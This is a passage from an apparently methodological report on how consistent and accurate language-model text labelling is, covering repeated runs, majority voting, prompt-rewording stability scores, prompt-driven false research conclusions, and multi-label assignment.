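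Answer length is another likely cause. The survey prompt included an instruction to return only the survey answer and its category, with no explanation. Atıl and colleagues set no such limit, and they suggest that asking for a single letter might reduce instability. The financial news results also fit this explanation, because both exceptions were reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. In that test they sometimes went into long loops. Their small size alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, since Command R7B, another model with 7 billion parameters, was much more consistent.

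The strongest evidence comes from *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), which also tested Mixtral-8x7B. The study asked models each question ten times, using a corrected version of the benchmark from which Atıl and colleagues had taken their four academic subjects. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 99% of the questions. In the earlier experiment, with a temperature of zero and worked examples in the prompt, it gave the same answer all ten times on only 7% to 63% of the questions in those four subjects. The newer study used a looser standard and different questions, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pinhanez and colleagues also ran Mixtral on their own hardware and limited most answers to three tokens. Together, these two conditions apparently did more for stability than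 setting the temperature to zero, though the comparison can't separate their effects.

Running a model on private hardware doesn't always make its output repeatable. For example, Megahed and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models on their own machine, and Llama 3.2 also ran locally in the survey study. One possible cause of the variation is that software often stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it. Xin and colleagues note that this changes how later sums are grouped, so a second run could differ from the first even when nobody else is using the machine.

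### Voting over repeated runs

The voting that Lin and colleagues used on shuffled prompts can also settle labels that change between identical runs. Suppose a model gives its most likely label with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. That label wins at least two of three votes with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243, or 0.972. At p = 0.6 it is 0.216 + 0.432, or only 0.648.

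| Probability in one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |

Voting helps most with items that are already fairly stable. If an item gets its most common label in 90% of runs, a majority vote over three runs returns that label 97.2% of the time. An item that gets its most common label in 60% of runs would need about 90 runs to reach the same rate.

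Suppose a job has two categories and 1,000 items, of which 900 always get the same label, 70 get their more common label 90% of the time, and 30 get it 60% of the time. Between two single runs, about 27 items would change label. If each result is instead a majority vote over three runs, about 17 would still change, nearly 14 of them among the 30 most ambiguous items. When the first two runs agree, a third can't change the outcome, so only the 27 or so items on which they differ need a third run. The vote then takes about 2,027 calls instead of 3,000.

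The assumption of independent runs is doubtful at temperature zero, where most of the variation comes from the server. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a prompt's position within a server batch usually doesn't affect its result. Three copies of a prompt that arrive together may therefore end up in the same batch, get the same rounding and return the same label, so they count as one vote. In a deterministic mode at temperature zero, every vote is identical, so voting is pointless. To get votes that can differ, the program has to vary something, such as the seed at a higher temperature or the order of the items in a multi-item prompt.

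### The same wrong label every time

Neither voting nor a deterministic mode ensures that a label is correct. If a model gives the right label with probability 0.4 and a single wrong label with probability 0.6, majority voting lowers the chance of getting the right label to 0.352 over three runs and 0.267 over nine.

GPT-3.5 was much more stable than GPT-4o on college mathematics in the experiment by Atıl and colleagues. It gave the same answer all ten times on 89% of the questions, but that answer was right on only 34% of all questions and wrong on 55%. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on only half of the questions, and nearly all of those answers were right.

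Similarly, in the survey study, Mistral NeMo reproduced all its labels exactly, but they matched the human coders' labels less well than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's average F1 over the categories was only about 0.7 before the researchers trained it further on their own data. In the financial news study, the models agreed with the news service's tags on 76% to 88% of articles, and a majority vote across all the models was not materially better. The question in the prompt was whether a share would beat the market the next day, and none of the models predicted this better than chance.

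Disagreement between runs can still be a useful reason to have a person check an item, but it catches a smaller share of errors when a model is very consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 0.7. It gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 96% of the questions and was wrong on about 19% overall. Someone who reviewed only the inconsistent answers would have missed about 17 of every 19 errors.

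## Changing the wording of the prompt: labels and conclusions

A model can return the same label every time it receives a prompt and still change the label when someone rewords the prompt. Labels ought to change when the new wording alters the task, but they often change even when it is only meant to restate the same instructions.

Wording can also affect whether an item appears at all, as with the instruction to count the cards, or how many labels it gets, as when a prompt asks for all relevant categories first. But most research on wording is about how it affects which label an item gets and the conclusions people draw from the labels.

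### Prompt Stability Scoring

Researchers who employ human coders often check whether the same coder gives the same answer twice and whether different coders agree. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, adapted both checks to prompts. Their procedure, which they also published as a software package, works as follows:

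1. Label up to 500 items 30 times with the original prompt. Compute Krippendorff's alpha, with each run in the place of a coder.
2. Have PEGASUS, a language model fine-tuned for paraphrasing, write ten rewordings at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5. The higher the temperature, the further the rewordings drift from the original. The part of the prompt that specifies the format of the answer stays the same.
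3. Label the items three times with every rewording. Compute alpha for each temperature, with each rewording in the place of a coder.
4. Estimate the error by bootstrapping. Draw a new sample from the labelled items, with repeats allowed, compute alpha again, and do this 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much alpha depends on which items happened to be in the sample.

The temperature in the second step applies only to the paraphraser. The model that labels the items stays at 0.1 throughout.

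The first alpha is a baseline. If it is 0.95 and alpha for mild rewordings is 0.70, the wording causes most of the disagreement. If both are 0.70, the labels are unstable even without rewording.

Barrie and colleagues tried the procedure on six collections of texts with two versions of the task for each, which took about 3.1 million labels. They used GPT-3.5, so the scores are now history. Repeating the same prompt gave an alpha above 0.8 for most of the twelve tasks. Rewording lowered the scores, and for some tasks it did so even at low temperatures, where the rewordings still made sense. The four least stable tasks were:

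- guessing from a short profile whether a voter chose Biden or Trump, without the voter's party or ideology
- judging whether newspaper articles were positive, negative or neutral
- the same task with short articles only
- deciding whether tweets were for Trump, against Trump or neither

Barrie and colleagues attribute low stability to texts that don't suit the task and to poorly defined categories. The voter profiles, for example, didn't suit the task because they lacked the two facts that would have helped most. The categories for the tweets were poorly defined because "neither" brought in many in-between cases.

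The length of the articles doesn't explain their instability. The researchers had expected short articles to be easier, but both sets of short articles were among the four worst. A contradiction in the prompt may have contributed. One instruction was to label each article positive or negative, but the format instruction also allowed neutral. Rewording the prompt could easily shift the balance between the two.

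When the researchers repeated these four tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the labels were more stable in all of them except the voter profiles. A better model can apply a vague instruction more consistently, but it can't recover information that isn't in the text.

Some of the apparent instability came from the format of the answers. In a task about the most important issue facing Britain, the model was supposed to answer with a number, such as 40 for the environment, but sometimes wrote a sentence like "This text is about the environment". In the alpha calculation, the sentence counted as a different label. Discarding such answers raised the scores considerably. Researchers should therefore also report how many answers they discarded, as with F1.

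The researchers suggest examining any prompt that scores below 0.8. All their tests cost about $158, but a 2% sample of the items, which cost about $3, was enough to show the basic trends for most tasks.

### Rewording in more recent studies

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a similar test on a prompt for rating how exposed job tasks are to automation. GPT-5.4 wrote three rewordings that kept every numerical threshold and rule. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, 84.3% to 88.7% kept their original label of exposed or not exposed. On the full scale of exposure levels, 96% to 98% stayed within one step of their original level.

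*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found larger effects on TREC, a standard collection of questions to classify. For both models tested, agreement between pairs of equivalent prompts varied by over 40 percentage points.

People also apply reworded instructions differently. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten annotators scored answers using the same rewordings as the models, and the average overlap between their scores was 0.78. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even with identical instructions. For the models, the researchers measured that kind of disagreement separately by running a fixed prompt five times.

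If rewording mainly changes the labels of ambiguous items, it could help to find them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this idea with 64 prompts per text and two possible labels. It measured disagreement with Gini impurity, which for a share p of prompts choosing one label is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The result is 0 if all 64 prompts produce the same label, 0.375 if they split 48 to 16 between two labels, and 0.5 if they split evenly. Labels often varied most across prompts for texts that people found hard to code. But the strength and direction of this relationship varied between models, so consistent labels across prompts don't guarantee that a text is easy to code.

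### From changed labels to wrong conclusions

Social scientists often use labels to test hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A few changed labels may have no effect on the result of such a test, or may reverse it. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions from a model's labels differed from those based on human labels. They call a wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model or prompt "LLM hacking", even when the mistake is honest. The term is an analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant.

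The researchers repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For every hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma and GPT-4o families, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

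The conclusion can be wrong in four ways. Suppose a shop compares 500 messages from new customers with 500 from regular customers. With groups of this size, a difference of about six percentage points in the share of billing messages is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Error | Correct shares, new and regular | Shares from the model's labels | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
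| Type I, false positive | 30% and 31% | 26% and 35% | Regular customers have more billing problems |
| Type II, missed effect | 25% and 35% | 29% and 32% | There is no clear difference |
| Type S, wrong sign | 25% and 35% | 36% and 27% | New customers have more billing problems |
| Type M, wrong size | 25% and 35% | 22% and 42% | The difference is 20 points instead of 10 |

Baumann and colleagues combine the first three into one figure:

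risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) ÷ 2

The Type I rate covers only hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover only those where they do. Dividing the sum of the three rates by two therefore gives both groups of hypotheses equal weight. GPT-4o had rates of 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, for a risk of about 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

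Random labels had a false positive rate of 8%, far lower than GPT-4o's. Random errors affect both groups alike, so they tend to blur differences rather than create them. A model can make more errors in one group than in the other, which makes the groups appear to differ when they don't.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this, as Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). Suppose new and regular customers each send 500 messages, and 30% of the messages in each group are about billing. The model recognizes all the billing messages from new customers but misses a third of those from regular customers, who tend to write things like "same problem as last month". It labels 95% of all messages correctly, yet it puts the share about billing at 30% for new customers and 20% for regular ones. That false difference is clearly statistically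 significant.

### How much depends on the prompt

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

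These figures come from searching at least 90 combinations of model and prompt for each hypothesis, so they don't show the effect of rewording alone. With only the seven best models, which had an average false-positive rate of about 27%, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a difference. If errors had been independent across the 35 or more combinations, a false positive would have been possible for practically all of these hypotheses, so the combinations evidently shared many of their right and wrong conclusions.

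Baumann and colleagues then used a regression to see what predicted a wrong conclusion. The table shows each factor's share of the explained variation but omits the interactions between accuracy and task or model.

| Factor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
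| Accuracy of the labels (F1) | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt contained examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was short or detailed | 0.01% |

The regression doesn't show that prompts are unimportant. It explained only 15.4% of the variation and measured just two features of a prompt's wording. It also treats accuracy as a separate factor, so if a prompt prevents errors by making the labels more accurate, that benefit isn't counted as an effect of the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge. The 2.5% for the model is misleading for the same reason, since the risk fell from 50.3% with the smallest Llama model to 31.6% with the largest.

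The regression shows that adding examples or detail to the prompt gives little protection beyond any gain in accuracy. Rewording it can still reverse an individual conclusion, especially a borderline one. When the human labels gave a p-value just above the 0.05 threshold, the false-positive rate approached 70%.

### Human labels and what the corrections cost

Collecting more human labels was the most effective remedy in the experiment. With 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than for any method that used a model. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones and analysing the mixture didn't help much, as the false-positive rate stayed at 30% to 38%.

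However, the comparison favours the human labels. The researchers removed items on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as the truth, so a sample of human labels contained no errors by definition, although people do make mistakes in practice.

Statistical corrections use a human-labelled sample to estimate the model's errors and adjust the result. In the shop example, the model finds billing problems in 20% of regular customers' messages. If someone checks 50 random messages and finds five billing messages that the model missed, a simple correction adds 5/50, or ten points, which gives the correct share of 30%. But with only 50 messages, the correction has a standard error of about four points, so the corrected result is much less certain.

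Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate versions. Design-based Supervised Learning combines the model's labels with human labels for items chosen with known probabilities. Confidence-Driven Inference has people label more of the items the model probably got wrong, corrects for that selection, and adjusts how much weight the model's labels get. Both methods greatly reduced false positives, and Confidence-Driven Inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But they also missed more effects, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture.

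Human labels can also help to choose a model. Picking the model that did best on the labelled sample lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. The gain is smaller, but this doesn't complicate the analysis.

### Definitions, examples and decision rules

Besides paraphrasing a prompt, researchers can add information to it. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, tested three additions: descriptions of the labels, short notes on how to handle particular cases, and a few examples for each label. They tried all eight combinations with 1, 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 items per prompt on two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one task, the models sorted the titles of bills in the US Congress into 21 policy topics plus a class for bills about private individuals. In the other, they classified survey answers as emotional or neutral.

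Most of the improvement came from adding a little context to a bare list of labels. Adding more usually helped only slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy. For the bills, accuracy was highest with more than one title per prompt in more than half of the configurations, but it fell noticeably at 1,000 titles, especially with GPT-4o. In the tweet experiment, several models also identified topics better with many items in a prompt.

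The best example of a decision rule is a note about abortion. The codebook places bills on abortion under civil rights, but the models often chose health. Both topics are reasonable, and a bill's title doesn't indicate which one the codebook uses. A one-sentence rule can supply that convention, but rephrasing the request can't. The rule doesn't help with other bills, though, and someone has to notice the problem before writing it. Gunes and colleagues drew on their knowledge of the field and on small trials with the models to do this.

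According to Camuffo and colleagues, a model given a vague definition may instead judge superficial features, such as how fluent or promotional a business pitch is. They recommend describing what each label or point on a scale looks like in practice. Their advice fits the results of Barrie and colleagues, whose least stable tasks included those with poorly defined categories.

Examples show how a definition applies, but their effect is harder to predict. Baumann and colleagues found slightly fewer wrong conclusions when prompts contained examples, and they recommend using them. Gunes and colleagues found that the value of extra context depended on the model, the task and the number of items per prompt, so a setup that works for bill titles has to be tested again on survey answers.

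Better wording can therefore remove errors caused by a missing convention or a vague category, but not all sensitivity to wording. The automation prompt already had numerical thresholds and consistency rules, and every rewording kept them, but more than a tenth of the labels still changed.

### Accurate prompts and stable prompts

A prompt that produces more accurate labels doesn't necessarily produce more stable ones. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) compared different prompts for the same medical task and model. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. The flip rate here is the share of items whose label changes when the prompt is paraphrased, not when the same prompt is run again.

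They then tried to improve both at once. In each round, a program measured a prompt's accuracy and its flip rate over three paraphrases. A language model received the wrong and unstable cases and proposed new prompts, and the program kept the best one if its score was higher than before. With equal weights, the score was

0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The researchers compared this with choosing prompts by accuracy alone. They tested three models on three tasks: deciding whether a medical record supports an instruction, judging whether a model's answer is correct, and identifying the type of multiple sclerosis recorded in a patient's notes. The table shows four of the nine results.

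| Model and task | Accuracy, chosen for accuracy | Accuracy, chosen for both | Flip rate, chosen for accuracy | Flip rate, chosen for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, instructions | 63.3% | 52.7% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, correct answers | 58.0% | 53.3% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructions | 82.7% | 78.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple sclerosis | 83.3% | 84.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% |

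Across the nine combinations, the average flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, and average accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Stability improved in eight of the nine. Each test used only 50 examples, so small differences may be due to chance.

The results for Llama 4 Maverick show the danger of rewarding stability. With the new prompt, its flip rate fell by 27 points, but its accuracy on a yes-or-no question ended up close to chance. The formula still scored the new prompt higher because it gives equal weight to a point of stability and a point of accuracy. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero. It makes more sense to set a minimum accuracy, then choose the most stable prompt that meets it.

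Agreement between prompts does not guarantee accurate labels either. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, some prompts with low accuracy agreed with others on up to 71% of the labels.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

Testing many prompts and keeping the best one also makes that prompt look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 50 items. The standard error of each score is 5.7 points, so if the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would average about 88%. In practice, different prompts lead to many of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used one fixed set of 50 examples for each task, so their final accuracies may be somewhat too high. Measuring the chosen prompt's accuracy on new items solves this problem.

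A more serious bias arises when a researcher chooses a prompt based on the conclusion it produces. Camuffo and colleagues warn that labels have become so cheap that people can keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want. Even an honest researcher may revise the prompt when a result looks odd and stop when it looks plausible, which favours whatever the researcher already believed. Readers then see one prompt and one significant result, with no mention of the discarded versions.

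To prevent this, Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the hypotheses, models, prompts and settings before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. Prompt Stability Scoring is a weaker safeguard. A program writes the paraphrases, so the researcher can't simply select the ones whose results agree, although the software allows manual edits.

### Several prompts, runs and models

Another option is to label each item with several prompts and combine the results. Camuffo and colleagues make this part of a protocol based on five sources of variation:

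| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of what is being measured | "Innovative" has no definition, so the model rewards enthusiastic language |
| Prompt and context | The order of the labels affects the choice |
| Preferences of the model | Two models lean towards different labels |
| Extraction of the label | A program expects "40" and receives a sentence |
| Combination of results | A majority vote gives a label, but a rule requiring unanimity gives none |

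In their demonstrations on typical tasks from business research, changes in definitions, context, phrasing and model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

The protocol uses P prompts, S repeated runs and M models, so each item needs P × S × M calls, or 27 with three of each. Comparing labels while varying only one of these at a time shows whether the disagreement comes from the wording, the repeated runs or the choice of model. The researchers also specify in advance how to combine the labels, and they report the variation along with the final result.

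A majority vote across prompts, like one across repeated runs, may confirm an error they all share. For example, the vote may settle on "health" when none of the prompts contains the rule about abortion. Camuffo and colleagues therefore treat their protocol as a way to reduce variation and leave the remaining bias to methods that use human labels. They advise against relying on a model's labels at all for decisions such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, and for concepts whose meaning experts dispute, where a more consistent label would hide the disagreement.

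## One item in several categories

Suppose a city guide has a language model sort businesses into restaurants, bars, cafés and shops, and one place serves dinner until ten and cocktails until two. If visitors use the categories as search filters, the guide should list the place under both restaurants and bars. If the guide is counting businesses and the category totals have to add up to the number of businesses, the place needs a single label. The instruction "sort these businesses into restaurants, bars, cafés and shops" fits either purpose, so the model could wrongly return both labels for the count or only "restaurant" for the filters.

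Some sets of categories overlap far more than others. In *MarginSel* (2025), Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, listed every label that might apply to a text. It gave only one candidate for 82.2% of the texts in a medical dataset. In a dataset about distorted thinking, with categories such as "overgeneralization" and "mind reading", it gave several candidates for 96.4% of the texts. Some of those candidates were surely wrong, but asking a model for all candidates on a small sample is a quick way to check whether categories exclude each other.

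Training people to apply the categories doesn't necessarily remove the overlap. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports low agreement on evaluative language even among annotators who had trained for a semester, and suggests that several answers could be plausible for the same text. The researchers also struggled to judge the labels because they didn't know which words each annotator had focused on. They recommend having annotators mark the expression each label is based on, which would also show whether two labels refer to different parts of the text.

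### How many labels models add

In *Order from Chaos*, Kamen (2025) measured how many labels models give when the prompt allows several. Ten models sorted 8,660 texts into the 690 categories of a taxonomy that online advertisers use to describe content. Human experts had already given each text one or more of these categories, 4.01 on average. Every model received the same prompt, with instructions to list all the categories that fit, use no others, and answer "None" if nothing fitted.

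Kamen defines two ratios for each text:

- Inflation ratio = labels from the model ÷ labels from the experts
- Hallucination ratio = out-of-set labels from the model ÷ all labels from the model

Kamen gives each model's average number of labels rather than its inflation ratio, so the third column below shows those averages divided by 4.01. Precision and recall here compare the model's labels for each text with the experts' labels, which are treated as correct.

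| Model | Labels per text | Relative to experts | Out-of-set labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grok | 5.23 | 1.30 | 1.0% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.36 | 1.34 | 0.7% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.41 | 1.35 | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.73 | 1.43 | 2.1% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 6.21 | 1.55 | 1.1% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
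| Claude 3.5 | 6.32 | 1.58 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.08 | 1.77 | 5.4% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 8.81 | 2.20 | 1.6% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.51 | 2.62 | 5.9% | 0.40 | 0.87 |

All ten models gave more labels than the experts. Llama 3.3 70B found the largest share of the experts' labels, but the experts hadn't chosen 60% of the labels it gave. Nearly all the extra labels were categories from the list. Removing the labels that weren't on it lowers Llama's average number of labels only from 10.51 to 9.91. The models are all more than a year old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

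The ten models' scores average 50% for accuracy and 73% for recall. The paper's abstract gives much lower averages, including 34% for accuracy and 45% for recall, but these numbers are the relative gaps between the best and worst models.

The hallucination ratio depends only on the model's answer and the list of categories, but the inflation ratio depends just as much on how many labels the experts gave. If they had given two labels per text instead of four, gpt-oss-120b would have had an inflation ratio of 2.68, which is worse than Llama 3.3 70B's current ratio. If they had given six, half of the models would have seemed to give too few labels.

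Kamen's definition averages the inflation ratios of individual texts, so texts with few human labels have a large influence. Suppose experts give one label to one text and seven to another, while a model gives four to each. Both use eight labels in total, but the model's inflation ratios are 4 and 0.57, which average 2.29. The ratio also rises if a model writes both "sports" and "soccer" where an expert wrote only "soccer". Kamen defines a version that removes the broader label in such cases, but gives no separate results for it.

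Some of the extra labels may be right, because people also miss labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators searched more than 10,000 texts for clues about the speaker. They missed some that a model found, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgements, so the labels could not influence those judgements. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), by contrast, two annotators corrected labels that a model had assigned. They agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time, but this figure may be too high, because it is easier to accept a label than to think of it independently.

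Combining several models can remove labels that only one of them chose. Kamen and Kamen (2025), in *Majority Rules*, report an F1 up to 65% higher than the strongest single model's. Kamen writes that the combination eliminated out-of-set labels and reduced inflation, which makes sense because different models are unlikely to invent the same category name. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a majority vote of three models on election-related posts generally agreed better with human labels than single models did, especially when the models came from different companies. The vote still had trouble with subjective categories such as satire.

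### SelectOne and SelectAll

With categories that exclude each other, every double assignment is an error, and the layout of the answer affects how often it happens. The experiments by Wang and colleagues on prompts with many texts compared three ways of asking for the same classification. For five film reviews, they work like this:

- Label each text: the model writes "positive" or "negative" for reviews 1 to 5.
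- SelectAll: the model lists the numbers of the positive reviews and then the numbers of the negative ones, all in one answer.
- SelectOne: the model lists the positive reviews in one call and the negative reviews in another, without seeing its first list.

In SelectOne and SelectAll, a model could get a text wrong by putting it in the wrong list, in several lists or in none. As the tweet section noted, SelectAll lowered average accuracy by 12.1 points and SelectOne by 32. The table shows results for ten texts per prompt from *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025).

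| Model | Label each text | SelectAll | SelectOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 68.7% | 53.2% | 23.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.2% | 56.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 62.4% | 39.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.4% | 65.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9% | 66.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.4% | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.9% | 78.8% | 66.3% |

GPT-4 lost only about 3 points with SelectAll but more than 15 with SelectOne. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* that a model can take earlier lists into account when it writes them all in one answer, but not when it writes them in separate calls, which led to more double assignments and omissions. The paper charts these two errors without stating their rates, so it's unclear how much of the 32-point drop comes from double assignment.

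Separate decisions cause so many of these errors because each additional category is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose there are four categories, and the model decides separately for each one whether a text belongs there, with a 90% chance of being right each time. It would get all four decisions right for 0.9⁴, or 66%, of texts. About 25% would end up in several categories, 7% in none, and 2% in a single wrong one. With two categories, 81% of texts would be right. The results partly fit this pattern. With ten texts per prompt, SelectOne lowered accuracy by 31 points on a task with four categories and 42 on one with three, compared with 21 to 30 points on the four tasks with two.

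The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. For film reviews, the prompt for labelling each text required an answer of either positive or negative, while the SelectAll prompt asked for the texts that fit each category and didn't rule out listing a text twice. A review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot could reasonably go in both lists. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the categories were grammatically acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and a sentence is much less likely to fit both of those.

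Wang and colleagues then added a worked example that labelled every text before listing the numbers. With SelectAll, this raised GPT-4's score from 78.8% to 81.8% and Llama 3 70B's from 72.9% to 79.2%, almost closing the gap for both, though Mixtral got worse. They didn't test any reasoning models, which can write such labels without an example, so the gap may be small for current models.

There is little reason to make a model write lists by category. It can label each item instead, and a few lines of code can then group the items by label. If each item has one label, no item can appear in two lists.

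### Too few labels

When an item belongs in several categories, requiring one label per item leaves out correct labels, and models often choose only one even when the prompt allows more. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions with two or more correct answers, on tasks such as tagging legal documents and identifying types of toxic comment. Nearly all the models selected too few answers on average, even though the prompt stated that every question had at least two correct ones. The best model, o3, got the complete set right on only 41.8% of questions.

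In Xu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.12 too few answers on average, whereas the closely related Llama 3.3 70B gave 6.5 more labels than the experts in Kamen's. Xu and colleagues offered at most 16 options, compared with Kamen's 690 categories, and three people had checked the correct answers. So whether a model gives too many or too few labels on one task is a poor guide to what it will do on another.

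The models often recognized individual answers but not how many there were. For three models, stating the correct number in the prompt raised the share of completely correct answers from 33% to 54%. In real work, nobody knows this number in advance, and stating the average number across all questions instead lowered the share to 27%. Telling the models to examine each option separately didn't help either.

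Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, offer an explanation based on Llama 3 models. When a model is about to write a label, it typically gives that label nearly all the probability and the others almost none, even those it writes next. For the cocktail restaurant, it might give "restaurant" 97% and "bar" 1%, then either write "bar" with a probability of 95% or stop. In a test with tweets about emotions, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step did not become the second label in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities were also a poor guide to whether the model would add another label. A low probability for "bar" at the first step therefore doesn't mean that the model will leave it out.

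Two methods don't rely on the model to decide when its list is complete, but they need access to the model's probabilities or training. Xu and colleagues repeatedly take the most likely option, remove it from the list and ask again, with "none of the above" as one way to stop. On five small open models without reasoning, this got an average of 30% more questions completely right than asking a separate yes-or-no question about every option, and it ran the model 64% fewer times. *Koa-decision* (2026) instead trains a model to divide its probability among all the correct labels, so a program can read them in one step.

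### Listing every relevant category first

Anyone who can set the output format can use a simpler method, which is to ask for a dominant category and either an associated one or "NONE" if only one category applies. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, applied it to 1,441 comments from 166 South Korean hospitals on software that helps clinicians make decisions. The seven categories included technology, organization and the people who use the system.

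In one comment, a clinician wanted mobile access to a patient list and complained that the hospital's IT team had been uncooperative. With the standard format, the model gave "technology" as the dominant category and "NONE" as the associated one, missing the organizational problem. The researchers suspected that once a model has written the dominant category, "NONE" is an easy way to fill the next field, so they reversed the order. In their format, Enum-First, the model lists all the relevant categories and then chooses the dominant one from the list. A program takes the associated category from the same list.

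They compared this with three additions to the instructions: Korean grammatical cues such as "because of", abstract patterns such as "X causes Y", and a request to consider all the categories before choosing. The table shows how often each of two open models gave only one category.

| Prompt | Magistral Small | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard format | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| With grammatical cues | 90.1% | 42.1% |
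| With abstract patterns | 92.6% | 48.4% |
| With a request to consider all categories | 83.8% | 25.1% |
| Enum-First | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| Enum-First with cues and request | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Human annotators assigned only one category to between 16.7% and 41.3% of the comments in a sample of 150. Enum-First brought Magistral into this range, but it made Qwen3 assign a second category to nearly every comment, even "XAI" (short for explainable AI). Asking Qwen3 to consider all the categories, without changing the format, was enough to bring it into the human range.

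The change in order may not fully explain the result, because the Enum-First prompt also told the models to include any category with a relevance of at least 2 out of 10. Such a low threshold would encourage extra labels in any format. A fairer test would use the same threshold with both formats. Choo and Hong also measured how many categories the models assigned, not whether they were correct, so a model could reach a rate in the human range by adding wrong categories.

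The published format may also have a bug. The program takes the second category in the list as the associated one. If the model lists technology and organization and then marks organization as dominant, the comment gets organization twice and loses technology. Taking the first listed category that isn't the dominant one would fix this.

Choo and Hong avoided examples in the prompt because examples can influence which categories a model chooses. Seven categories allow 42 combinations of a dominant and an associated category, too many to illustrate them all. In a pilot, examples that paired technology with organization led the model to use that pair too often. In another test with Magistral, replacing a few examples with a comprehensive set lowered the share of single-category answers only slightly, from 78.6% to 73.2%. But among the technology comments, the share labeled as being about the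 interface and features rose from 28.1% to 52.9%. Without human labels for these comments, we can't tell which figure is more accurate, but such a large change from examples alone is worrying.

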